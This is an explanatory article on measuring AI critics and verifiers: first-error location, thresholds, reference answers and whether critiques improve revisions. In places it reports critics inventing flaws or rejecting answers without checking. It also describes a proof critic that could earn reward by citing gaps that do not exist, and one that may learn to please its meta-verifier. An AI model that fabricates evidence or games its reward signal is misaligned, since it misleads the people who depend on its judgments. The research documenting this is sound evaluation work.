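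Scoring every step also brings back class imbalance. If 50 of 100 eight-step solutions contain one wrong step each, only 50 of the 800 steps are wrong. A critic that called every step correct would be 93.8% accurate and, with correct steps as the positive class, would have an F1 of 96.8%.

A less extreme example comes from a real paper, *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which reports 77.1% accuracy and an F1 of 79.7% for a PRM that judges single steps. The published precision and recall imply that about 57% of the steps were in the positive class. Putting every step in that class would give an F1 of about 73%, so the PRM beats this baseline by only about seven points.

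Labels for every step are useful for training, where each step needs a reward. For comparing critics, scoring only the first error relies on clearer labels and counts each solution once, regardless of its length.

### Accepting a neighbouring step

An evaluator could also give credit when the critic is off by one step. *PROCESSBENCH* and *MR-GSM8K* do not, although the boundaries between steps are partly arbitrary. For example, a false assumption and the calculation based on it may be annotated as one step but could also be split into two.

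However, accepting answers within one step of the true error makes guessing much easier. If the error is equally likely to be in any of five steps, a random guess is exactly right 20% of the time and within one step 52% of the time. With nine steps, the figures are 11% and 31%. Solutions average about five steps in the GSM8K subset and about nine in OlympiadBench, so a one-step tolerance would help critics most on the easiest problems.

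If a generator restarts from the step the critic named, it repeats some work when that step is one too early, but leaves the error in place when the step is one too late. Results are therefore more informative when the exact match remains the main score and the rates of one step early and one step late are reported separately.

### Turning step scores into a location

A PRM's predicted error location is the first step that scores below a threshold, so changing the threshold can change the prediction. Suppose steps 0 to 3 score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first error is at step 2. With a threshold of 0.5, the predicted location is step 2, which is correct, but with a threshold of 0.7 it is step 1.

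| Threshold | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Step 1 | Too early |
| 0.5 | Step 2 | Correct |
| 0.25 | Step 3 | Too late |
| 0.1 | No error | Missed |

Raising the threshold flags more solutions, so error recall can only rise. But first-error accuracy can fall, because the predicted first error may move from the true one to a correct step before it.

Long solutions make the threshold harder to choose, because each correct step is another chance for a false alarm. If a PRM has a 98% chance of accepting each correct step, independently of the others, it will accept 90% of error-free five-step solutions but only 83% of nine-step ones. A threshold that works on short solutions may therefore be too strict for long ones.

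Zheng and colleagues checked how much two PRMs would improve if each subset had its own threshold instead of the one chosen on GSM8K. On OlympiadBench, the new threshold raised Skywork-PRM-7B's acceptance recall from 31.9% to 48.1%, but its first-error accuracy rose only from 17.9% to 18.9%. F1 rose from 22.9 to 27.1. The original threshold had caused many of the false alarms, but it wasn't the main reason the PRM failed to find errors.

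*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) uses GSM8K to choose both the threshold and the way of reading the scores. One option uses the change in score from the end of one step to the end of the next. Each model's GSM8K result comes from the same data used to make these choices, so the other three subsets are the fairer test.

Gan and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.5. Their PRM estimates the chance that the solution so far contains no unresolved error. It updates this chance at every step with two further estimates, the probability that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability that it repairs an invalid one:

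new chance = old chance × (1 − break probability) + (1 − old chance) × repair probability

Suppose the chance is 98% after step 0 of the ticket solution. If step 1 has a break probability of 70% and a repair probability of 10%, the chance drops to about 30%. If step 2 then corrects the subtraction, with a break probability of 5% and a repair probability of 80%, the chance rises to 84%. The PRM would still mark step 1 as the first error, because that is where the chance first fell below one half. Removing the repair estimate lowered the PRM's average F1 on *PROCESSBENCH* by only 1.3 points, perhaps because the benchmark doesn't score what happens after the first error.

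### Scores in 2026

The figures for GPT-4o and o1-mini date from 2024, and the *MR-GSM8K* figures come from models of the same period or earlier. The table lists the older *PROCESSBENCH* results alongside those from two papers published in 2026.

| Critic | Results from | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (PRM) | 2024 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
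| GPT-4o | 2024 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| PRM by Gan and colleagues | 2026 | 73.5 | 71.5 | 60.9 | 57.1 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 2026 | 81.8 | 67.3 | 66.8 | 66.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, method by Wang and colleagues | 2026 | 87.4 | – | – | – | – |

PRMs have improved a great deal since Math-Shepherd, especially on the olympiad problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM has the highest average of the PRMs in the table. Gan and colleagues attribute its lead over their own PRM to its much larger set of step labels. Both PRMs score far below o1-mini, which could reason at length before answering.

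Wang and colleagues report results only for GSM8K. When DeepSeek-V3.2 judged each solution in a single pass, it located the first error in 80.7% of the flawed solutions and accepted 79.3% of the sound ones, for an F1 of 80.0. Their method raised the share of sound solutions accepted to 95.3% and left the share of first errors located unchanged, so the whole gain in F1 came from fewer false alarms.

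Neither 2026 paper tested that year's frontier models, so o1-mini's 87.9 is a score to beat but doesn't show how well the best current critics perform. A new test of those models would need to account for possible contamination, because the solutions and their labels have been public since 2024 and may be in the training data.

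## How often does a critic flag a wrong answer without finding the error?

Critics often flag a wrong answer without finding the error when the error lies in a long chain of reasoning. In a study of physics solutions, critics that flagged a flawed solution named the right step less than half the time. When the error contradicts a sentence in a source document, though, critics nearly always point to the right passage.

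The ticket solution from the previous section shows how a critic can correctly flag an answer as wrong without finding the error. Four friends buy $12 tickets with $6 off the total, and the error is in step 1, which has 48 − 6 = 44. All five reviews in the table give the verdict "wrong".

| Basis for the flag | What the critic writes | Verdict | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real error | Step 1 is wrong because 48 − 6 is 42. | Right | Right |
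| Lucky guess | The solution is wrong. (It writes this about most solutions.) | Right | None |
| Invented flaw | Step 0 is wrong because there are five friends. | Right | Wrong |
| Late symptom | Step 2 is wrong because each friend pays $10.50. | Right | Wrong |
| Mismatch with the critic's own answer | I get $10.50, so there must be a mistake somewhere. | Right | None |

Error recall counts all five reviews as successes, and so does every score calculated from it. Balanced accuracy penalizes random flagging, but it doesn't reveal whether a critic only compares final answers with its own. If such a critic solves every problem correctly, it will flag every wrong answer and accept every right one without reading the steps.

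### Physics solutions with and without the answer

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models write numbered solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong final answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite a false step. The 107 flawed solutions contain only mistakes the models made themselves. Physicists reviewed 174 of the solutions, and two language models debated the labels for all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

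Eight critics, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, looked for the first false step under several conditions. The last column is the share of the 107 flawed solutions where the critic both flagged the solution and named the marked step.

| What the critic saw | Balanced accuracy | Exact location |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no reference answer | 61.4% | 19.6% |
| Whole solution, no reference answer | 63.7% | 26.1% |
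| Whole solution and the correct answer, described as unverified | 71.2% | 29.1% |
| Whole solution and the correct answer, described as known to be correct | 79.6% | 37.9% |
| Its own verdict from the second row, then the known answer, with a chance to revise | 78.3% | 41.8% |

Giving the critic the known answer raised its balanced accuracy by 16 points, but its score for locating the error exactly rose by only 12. The next table shows where the critic placed its flags with and without the known answer.

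| Result on the 107 flawed solutions | No reference answer | Known answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, or flagged without naming a step | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| Flag before the first error | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Flag on the first error | 26.1% | 37.8% |
| Flag after the first error | 20.9% | 34.7% |

With the answer, misses fell by 22 points, but late flags rose by 14, more than exact flags did. Among flags that named a step, the share naming the right one rose only from 42% to 45%. A critic that works backwards from a wrong conclusion would tend to flag late, although Yeadon and colleagues note that their design doesn't establish that the critic did so.

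Most of the misplaced flags were more than one step from the label. Accepting flags within one step raised the success rate without the answer by 11.1 points, but placing the same flags at random would have raised it by 13.6. The labels are a more serious concern, because when the physicists and the language models both named a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. On the 19 solutions where both agreed with the final label, the exact-location rate was 38% without the answer and 63% with it. The errors in those solutions are probably clearer than average, so the true rates may lie between these figures and the ones for all 107 solutions.

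The known answer helped only on solutions with a wrong final answer, where it raised error recall by 29.9 points. On the 24 flawed solutions with a correct final answer, recall fell by 8.3 points (with an interval from a fall of 19.6 to a rise of 3.0), even though the prompt warned that a correct answer doesn't imply sound reasoning.

Yeadon and colleagues also scored a rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the reference. The rule flags 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and no correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. That is higher than the critics' average in any condition, even though the rule never locates an error.

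### When the reference answer is false

The researchers tested how much the verdicts depended on the reference by giving seven of the critics the same solutions with a false answer described as known to be correct. In one version, the false answer matched the solution's wrong conclusion. The share of these solutions that critics flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 39 points lower than with no reference.

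The false answer led critics to accept solutions even when they had already found the error. In 177 cases, a critic had identified the exact first error without a reference answer. Critics accepted the solution in only 2 of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the matching false answer.

In the other version, critics saw one of 50 sound solutions along with a wrong answer from another model. The flag rate rose by 58 points. A critic can reasonably suspect a solution that contradicts an answer known to be correct, but these critics also had to say where the mistake was. In 165 of the 199 new flags (83%), they blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion. If the labels are right, those steps contained no error.

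A wrong reference answer can mislead a critic even if nobody planted it. While preparing the questions, Yeadon and colleagues judged 16 of 99 published reference answers to be incorrect or physically defective. They corrected the answers for the questions they kept, but a critic using the original answers could approve a wrong solution or invent an error in a correct one.

### Late flags in the work of agents

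An AI agent carries out a task using tools such as a search engine or a customer database, and one bad action can spoil many later ones. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 agent runs with a total of 8,509 steps. Human annotators labelled each step +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask.

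The benchmark reports two measures:

step accuracy = step labels that match the human labels / all steps

first-error accuracy = runs where the first −1 is at the same step as in the human labels / all runs

If neither the critic nor the annotators mark any step −1, the run counts as a success for first-error accuracy.

Suppose a run has ten steps, numbered from 0. The first error is at step 3, and every later step is wrong because it depends on that one. A critic labels steps 0 to 4 as correct and steps 5 to 9 as wrong. Eight of its ten step labels are right, and so is its verdict that the run contains an error. It still gets no credit for locating the first error, because it placed it at step 5 instead of step 3.

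The strongest of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with extended reasoning, had a step accuracy of 81.6% and a first-error accuracy of 65.8%. The gap was larger on the task sets with longer runs.

| Task set | Average steps per run | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia articles) | About 4 | 75.8% | 70.4% | 5 points |
| GAIA (web research) | About 7 | 79.7% | 65.2% | 15 points |
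| BFCL (calls to software functions) | About 10 | 81.8% | 64.0% | 18 points |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | About 14 | 83.4% | 63.6% | 20 points |

Fan and colleagues suggest that an early mistake causes others, and that the later ones are easier to find than the first. Their analysis of two models supports part of this explanation. Both models labelled too many steps as correct, and a critic that labels the first wrong step as correct can only flag a later one.

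The 16-point gap doesn't measure how often a correct flag points to the wrong step, because first-error accuracy also falls when a critic misses an error entirely or flags a clean run. It also rises with the number of clean runs, so a critic that never uses −1 gets credit for all of them. That is probably why a weak model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored slightly higher on first errors (37.5%) than on steps (35.3%). *PROCESSBENCH* avoids this problem by scoring sound and flawed solutions separately.

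### Rejections without a check

A critic can also reject a wrong answer without doing anything to justify it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied this with programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model wrote and defended an answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the debate format, a second copy of the strong model first reviewed the answer and argued for or against it.

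The weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, assessed programs written by Qwen3.5-35B. Another language model, Claude Opus, reviewed the transcripts and called 30% to 75% of the judge's correct rejections "lucky", depending on the format, meaning that the judge hadn't done the work needed to support them. For each transcript, Opus filled in a questionnaire about, for example, whether the judge had worked anything out for itself or had relied on what the other models said.

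These percentages are rough because the reviewer read about 20 transcripts for each type of outcome, and nobody had checked its labels against human ones. If 6 of 20 rejections were lucky, the 95% Wilson interval would be 15% to 52%, and for 15 of 20 it would be 53% to 89%. A lucky rejection may also name a real flaw if the judge repeated a sound objection from the debate. The label therefore measures whether the judge checked the answer, not whether it located the error.

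The same reviews show that a verdict score is a poor measure of how much checking a judge does. The table covers the three judges of programs, and its middle columns give the share of correct verdicts, both acceptances and rejections, for which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Judge | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic | Change in macro-F1 with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 98% | +14.0 points |
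| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 31% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes in macro-F1 are too small to distinguish from zero. When gpt-oss-20B had a critic's argument to rely on, it largely stopped checking, but its verdicts were about as accurate as before, so macro-F1 alone would not reveal the change.

Stronger critics usually have better reasons for flagging a wrong answer. Mahmud audited all 1,309 cases in which 12 critics correctly flagged faulty hardware code and found that they cited the real defect in 94% of them. Language models labelled the explanations sound or spurious, and a person checked all those labelled spurious but not those labelled sound, so the true figure could be somewhat lower.

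One critic was also much weaker than the average suggests. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained only 41%, so it missed the defect in about 45% of the faulty designs it flagged. Stronger models sometimes did the same. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both flagged a design that handled its reset signal wrongly, but they objected to a legal piece of code and never mentioned the reset.

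### Why contradictions with a document are easier to place

*Eval-Pair Matrix* reports much better localization. The study starts with questions and their source passages. A language model picks one claim that decides the answer, changes it, and rewrites every passage that states it. In one example, it changes a 48% rise in a basketball league's attendance to 35%. Three models generate answers from the altered passages, then act as critics and compare the answers with the original passages.

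When these critics flagged an error, they cited one of the altered passages 94.0% to 98.5% of the time, depending on the generator and critic. The critics saw the original versions of these passages, so the text they cited contained the true value. On average, about three passages per question had been altered, and the full dataset has roughly 15 per question, so a random choice would have picked an altered one about a fifth of the time.

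The comparison with the physics study is loose, because the critics, tasks and units of location all differ. But several features of the inserted errors make them easier to place:

- The evidence is local. A critic only has to compare "35%" in the answer with "48%" in a passage, whereas a false step in a derivation may look wrong only to someone who knows the physics.
- The source passages contain no chain of consequences. A wrong step in a derivation affects the steps after it, and each of those is a tempting place for the flag.
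- Several locations can count as right. The median question had two altered passages, and citing either was enough.
- The researchers selected for clear contradictions. The main analysis kept a question only if the original passages contradicted the altered claim and the change affected the answer.

A critic can cite the right passage and still raise an invalid objection. One person reviewed 23 of the critics' catches and judged 21 to be sound. Of the other two, one was a right verdict for the wrong reason and one had a wrong label. One case in 23 is about 4%, but the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is 21%.

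The same review found the opposite problem among 25 apparent false alarms, where a critic had flagged an answer that didn't repeat the altered claim. In 22 of them, the critic had found a different, real error. One answer, for instance, credited a change in lease accounting to the wrong regulator. Scoring critics only on the inserted error would count those valid findings as mistakes.

### Checking whether the stated flaw is real

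A critic that is required to supply evidence can still invent it. Elasky and colleagues told their judges to reject a program only if they could give a specific input on which it failed and trace the wrong output. In one case, the program was correct and both debaters agreed, but the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, still rejected it, claiming that the program overwrote the last item in a list. The line just above the one it quoted prevents this. The judge then wrote two contradictory traces of the program, neither of which matched the real output.

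If the program had contained some other bug, the same invented objection would have counted as a caught error. The researchers suspect that asking for a counterexample encouraged such inventions. A simpler prompt improved the judge's verdicts in the format without a critic and left them essentially unchanged in debates.

For code, a more reliable check is to run the program on the input the critic names. In another debate, the critic said that a program printed 0 for the input 0, where the right output was 1. The program prints 4, so the critic was wrong about the output but had found an input on which the program fails. A test run would confirm the bug and show the real output.

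Most answers can't be tested by running them, so other checks compare parts of the critic's output with each other or with a known fault. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the critic rates how each source passage bears on a claim before it gives a verdict. A program accepts the verdict "refuted" only if the critic rated at least one passage as contradicting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or higher. Otherwise the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This removes "refuted" verdicts that the critic's ratings don't support, but it would still accept one based on a misread passage.

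*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* applies its right-reason rule to answers based on a document that has since been replaced. To get credit, the critic has to name that document and pick "replaced" from a fixed list of reasons, which also includes "not yet published" and "content error". Nobody has to grade explanations, but the method works only where the evaluator knows the fault in advance.

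A second model can also review the critic's reasoning, but that reviewer needs testing too, and labelled examples of bad reasoning are scarce. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), a paper on software security flaws, therefore inserts known errors into valid records of reasoning and measures whether the reviewer finds them. Natural errors may be harder to catch than inserted ones.

### Meta-verification in DeepSeekMath-V2

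Shao and colleagues went further and used such a reviewer to train their critic of mathematical proofs. At first, the critic's training reward depended on its score for the proof and on using the required format, but not on whether the flaws it listed were real:

score reward = 1 − |critic's score − expert's score|

If experts had given a proof 0, the critic could earn the full reward by also giving 0 and citing a gap that didn't exist. To close this loophole, mathematicians rated a set of the critic's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on those ratings. It checks whether the stated flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The new reward multiplies the two results:

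reward = format reward × score reward × meta-verifier's rating

The format reward is 1 if the output follows the template and 0 if it doesn't. A correct score supported by invented flaws now gets a reward of 0 if the meta-verifier rates the analysis 0.

On proofs held back from training, the average rating of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores it gave the proofs were as accurate as before. Judging the critic by those scores alone would have missed the improvement. However, the ratings came from the meta-verifier, which had also supplied the training reward. Some of the gain may therefore come from the critic learning to satisfy that model, and only fresh ratings by mathematicians could show how much.

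The researchers also used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically. The critic analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks each analysis that reports a flaw. An analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to experts or are dropped.

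This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, though they give no figure. They argue that it works because confirming a stated flaw is easier than finding one. The meta-verifier examines only objections that the critic has raised, so the procedure relies on the repeated analyses to find the flaws. If the critic misses the same error in every analysis, the procedure labels the proof as correct.

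## Do better verdicts and locations lead to better corrections?

Better verdicts and locations often lead to better corrections, but the result also depends on how the generator responds to the critic. If the critic flags a correct answer as wrong, the generator may replace it with an incorrect one. Even when the critic finds a real error, the generator may fail to fix it.

### The net gain from revision

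Suppose the generator revises every flagged answer and keeps every accepted one. The number of correct answers then changes by

net gain = wrong answers flagged × share repaired − false alarms × share broken

The share repaired is the fraction of flagged wrong answers that revision corrects, and the share broken is the fraction of flagged correct answers that revision makes wrong. In the running example, the lenient critic flags 20 wrong answers and 18 correct ones, while the strict critic flags 80 wrong answers and 135 correct ones. If the share repaired is 50% and the share broken is 30%, revision with the lenient critic gains 20 × 0.5 − 18 × 0.3 = 4.6 correct answers, while revision with the strict critic loses 0.5. The table shows results for different values of the share broken and for a policy of revising every answer.

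| Share of false alarms broken | Lenient | Strict | Revise everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +4.6 | −0.5 | −220 |
| 10% | +8.2 | +26.5 | −40 |
| 0% | +10 | +40 | +50 |

Balanced accuracy is 59% for the lenient critic and 82.5% for the strict one in every row, so it can't show which critic leads to better revisions. That depends on the share repaired divided by the share broken, which plays the same role as the relative weight of the two mistakes in the earlier comparison. The strict critic is the better choice when this ratio is above 1.95. The ratio is 1.67 in the first row, which favors the lenient critic, and 5 in the second, which favors the strict one. Balanced accuracy, as shown earlier, weights the two mistakes as if the ratio were 9.

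Revision gains answers only if

flag precision > share broken / (share repaired + share broken)

If revision repairs 50% of the wrong answers that are flagged and breaks 30% of the correct ones, flag precision must exceed 37.5% for revision to help. The strict critic's flag precision is 37.2%, just below that limit. Flag precision drops as errors become rarer, so a critic that helps a weak generator can harm a stronger one, even if nothing else changes.

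Real critics can show the same conflict between balanced accuracy and net gain. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that judged and revised their own answers over several rounds. It compared a single verdict per round with three rules for combining nine verdicts. The last column is calculated from the published rates, assuming that half of the first answers are wrong.

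| Revise if "wrong" is the verdict of | Error recall | Acceptance recall | Balanced accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Correct answers broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single check | 68.3% | 66.9% | 67.6% | 6.2% | 10.9% | −2.4 points |
| Any of nine | 94.6% | 30.9% | 62.8% | 8.1% | 21.4% | −6.7 points |
| Most of nine | 70.2% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 6.3% | 12.7% | −3.2 points |
| All nine | 34.7% | 94.6% | 64.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | −1.3 points |

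The majority rule has the highest balanced accuracy, but it loses more than twice as many answers as the unanimous rule. It would do better than the unanimous rule only if more than about 70% of the first answers were wrong. None of the four rules beats leaving the answers alone unless at least 63% are wrong. (The paper's caption gives the last two published rates as shares of the wrong and the correct answers. Another of its tables treats such rates as shares of all answers, which would leave the order of the four rules unchanged.)

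### Accurate predictions, worse results

A critic can also intervene before the generator finishes. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic to predict, after each step of an agent's work, whether the run would fail. Its AUROC on held-out steps was 0.94. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to reconsider. It could intervene up to three times per run.

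The table shows the results on 100 HotPotQA questions, averaged over repeated runs. The last two columns are upper limits. One assumes that the critic interrupts only runs that would fail, and the other that someone always picks the better of two finished runs.

| Agent | Critic's AUROC | Success without critic | Best result with critic | Limit, perfect prediction | Limit, better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
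| Qwen-3-8B | 0.98 | 57.0% | 54.7% | +7.7 points | +11.0 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.97 | 70.3% | 70.3% | +4.7 points | +6.7 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.90 | 64.0% | 38.0% | +4.0 points | +11.0 points |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost 26 points, while GLM-4.7 lost none. The critic's accuracy, which was lowest on MiniMax-M2.1, explains little of the difference. With uncalibrated scores, the critic interrupted both agents about equally often (2.8 and 2.5 times per task), so the agents must have responded differently. MiniMax-M2.1 often failed to finish after an interruption, and the share of its runs that ended without any answer rose from 3% to 46%.

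Qwen-3-8B sometimes did the same. When asked which star of "Roseanne" appears in *Scream 2*, it had the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted. The agent then began to search, which triggered another interruption, and it ran out of steps without answering. Vasudev and colleagues found that all the harm came from tasks the agent would have solved in its first step or two.

The critic was also less accurate in use than its AUROC of 0.94 suggests. The held-out steps came from only 21 tasks, and AUROC doesn't show how many false alarms a given threshold causes. In one set of 100 runs, the critic interrupted Qwen-3-8B at least three times on 78 tasks, although the agent failed only 42 on its own. Those 78 therefore included at least 36 of the 58 tasks it could solve alone. Some of the later interruptions may have been justified, because the earlier ones had already led the agent astray.

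Vasudev and colleagues describe the effect with a formula for whole runs:

change in success = failure rate × recovery rate − (1 − failure rate) × disruption rate

The recovery rate is the share of failing runs that succeed with the critic, so it combines error recall with the share repaired. The disruption rate is the share of successful runs that fail with the critic, and it similarly combines false alarms with the share broken. In the set of 100 runs, 7 of 42 failures recovered and 11 of 58 successes were lost, a change of −4 points. The critic helps only if

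failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate)

which is 53% here. Perfect prediction removes the second term of the formula for the change, but the gain is still limited by how often the agent recovers. That is why the limit in the table is only 4 to 8 points.

The proposed test before deployment is to run about 50 tasks with and without the critic, estimate the failure, recovery and disruption rates, and use the critic only if the failure rate is comfortably above the limit. In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 89% of the time. The recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, which put the limit at 82%, so the test predicted a gain. On all 202 tasks, the best of four settings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. The p-value was 0.014, which would narrowly miss the usual 5% level if corrected for the four settings tried.

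The failure rate is above the limit exactly when more tasks recovered than were disrupted, so the pilot is simply a small side-by-side trial. It would almost certainly detect a 26-point fall, but it is much too small to confirm a 3-point gain. The ALFWorld pilot had only five or six successful runs per 50 tasks for estimating the disruption rate. Vasudev and colleagues also acknowledge that estimates from one kind of task may not hold for another.

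The warnings in this study contained no explanation of what was wrong. In a follow-up test, the agent's own model wrote a short explanation for each warning. Qwen-3-8B's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached alone, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

### Training the critic to help

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) treat telling right answers from wrong ones and giving useful feedback as separate skills. Their generator writes a solution to a mathematics problem, the critic judges and comments on it, and the generator revises it. They first trained the generator to follow critiques, then kept it fixed while training the critic by reinforcement learning.

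At first they rewarded the critic only for the outcome of the revision. Rewarding a correct revised answer produced a cautious critic, which kept correct answers correct but led to few repairs. Rewarding the change in correctness had the same effect, as expected, because the two rewards differ only by whether the first answer was right, which the critique can't affect. A third version gave 1 point for a repaired answer, 0.2 for a correct answer that stayed correct, and nothing otherwise. This critic was too aggressive. It lost 1 point for missing a repair but only 0.2 for breaking a correct answer, though either mistake means one fewer correct answer. With each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging either correct or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

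*Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages:

- In the first stage, the critic earns 1 point if its verdict on the original answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- In the second stage, it earns 1 point if the revised answer is correct, plus 0.2 if its verdict was right. A penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

With Qwen2.5-7B as both generator and critic, *Critique-RL* raised the accuracy of final answers by an average of 9.0 percentage points over using no critic on three test sets similar to the training data, and by an average of 5.7 points on two others. Part of this gain could come from the second attempt alone. However, on the first three sets, accuracy was also 7.3 points higher with *Critique-RL* than with a critic that had only been fine-tuned on example critiques, which also gave the generator a second attempt.

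The next table shows what each stage contributed for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Verdict accuracy is plain accuracy.

| Critic | MATH: verdict accuracy | MATH: final answers correct | AQuA: verdict accuracy | AQuA: final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9% | – | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuned on examples only | 66.5% | 44.2% | 62.0% | 46.5% |
| First stage only | 78.7% | 45.9% | 68.2% | 54.7% |
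| Second stage only | 79.7% | 47.6% | 66.5% | 53.9% |
| Both, but no verdict reward or penalty in the second | 77.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% | 53.5% |
| Both stages | 82.8% | 48.6% | 69.9% | 56.7% |

The full method has the most accurate verdicts and the most correct final answers on both sets, so the two are related, but one can improve a lot while the other barely changes. On MATH, the first stage raised verdict accuracy by 12 points and final accuracy by less than 2. On AQuA, the critic without a verdict reward in the second stage judged answers no better than the one fine-tuned on examples, yet final accuracy was 7 points higher with that critic. Its feedback may have been more useful, or it may have made as many wrong verdicts but fewer of the more harmful kind.

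The fine-tuned critic's results also show the effect of the share of first answers that are wrong. On MATH, where 63% were wrong, the critic's verdicts were only 3 points more accurate than flagging every answer, but revision still raised answer accuracy by 7 points. On AQuA, where half were wrong, revision lowered answer accuracy by 3.5 points.

### When one model plays every role

*Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two-part idea to web pages. A single model, Qwen3.5-9B, writes a page, critiques it and revises it. The critic sees the requirements and the source code but cannot run the page. During training, browser tests check which requirements the page meets, and the verdict reward is Youden's J for the critic's verdicts, scored against the test results. The second reward is the average improvement in the page's test score over three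 revisions based on the same critique. Training uses the verdict reward alone for the first 15 updates, then the improvement reward plus 0.2 times the verdict reward.

The table compares this schedule with other critic rewards on two benchmarks. The last row shows the results when the researchers trained the model to write and revise pages without any critique.

| Critic's reward | WebRise: first page | WebRise: revised | WebGen-Bench: first page | WebGen-Bench: revised |
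|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 36.9 | 40.5 | 26.6 | 33.2 |
| Improvement only | 34.3 | 38.0 | 22.7 | 34.6 |
| Both from the start | 37.3 | 39.5 | 29.1 | 33.2 |
| Verdicts first, then both | 39.1 | 41.5 | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| No critique | 35.6 | 40.0 | 22.6 | 26.7 |

The staged reward gave the best final scores, as in *Critique-RL*. Rewarding verdicts alone gave higher scores than rewarding improvement alone on WebRise and slightly lower scores on WebGen-Bench. The WebGen-Bench difference was 1.4 points on 647 test items, which could easily be due to chance.

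Training without critiques ended 12.2 points behind the staged method on WebGen-Bench, but its first pages were already 11.6 points behind. Revision added 4.7 points with the staged critic and 4.1 without a critique. On WebRise, it added 2.4 points with the critic and 4.4 without. These gains aren't strictly comparable, because a better first page leaves less to fix. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that training on critiques improves the model's first pages than that it improves its corrections.

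Meng and colleagues also adapted *Critique-RL* to their task. It scored 33.8 on WebRise, compared with 32.8 for the untrained model running the same loop, and 28.5 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 31.1. Its large gains in mathematics therefore did not carry over to web pages.

### Does revision need the location?

In *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location* (2023), Tyen and colleagues reported that the models of the time were poor at finding their own mistakes but could often repair a solution when told which step was wrong. Samanta and colleagues find the second result unsurprising, since continuing from a correct partial solution takes the same ability as writing a solution from scratch. They tested whether newer models could find the wrong step themselves.

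The models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, wrote one reasoning step at a time and marked the end of each step. When a solution was wrong, the model named the first faulty step. The software deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from what was left. This procedure raised accuracy by 20 to 40 points over ordinary reasoning when the researchers used an answer key to choose which solutions to revise.

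Better localization is only part of the reason. Writing in separate steps raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average before any correction. The process also stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key, so repeated attempts would have helped even if the restart points were badly chosen, especially on multiple-choice questions. Samanta and colleagues leave open whether the models correct their reasoning or just benefit from well-organized new attempts.

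Comparing restarts gives more direct evidence. When the models restarted at or before the first error, they reached the right answer two to four times as often as when they restarted later and kept the error. They restarted at or before the error in 60% to 80% of restarts when they wrote in marked steps, and in 30% to 45% when they wrote ordinary continuous reasoning.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. The researchers used three other models to locate the "true" first error, and all three answers matched only 51% of the time. When the answers differed, the researchers used the earliest step. Errors in easy problems may also be easier both to find and to fix, in which case the restart point doesn't explain part of the two- to fourfold difference.

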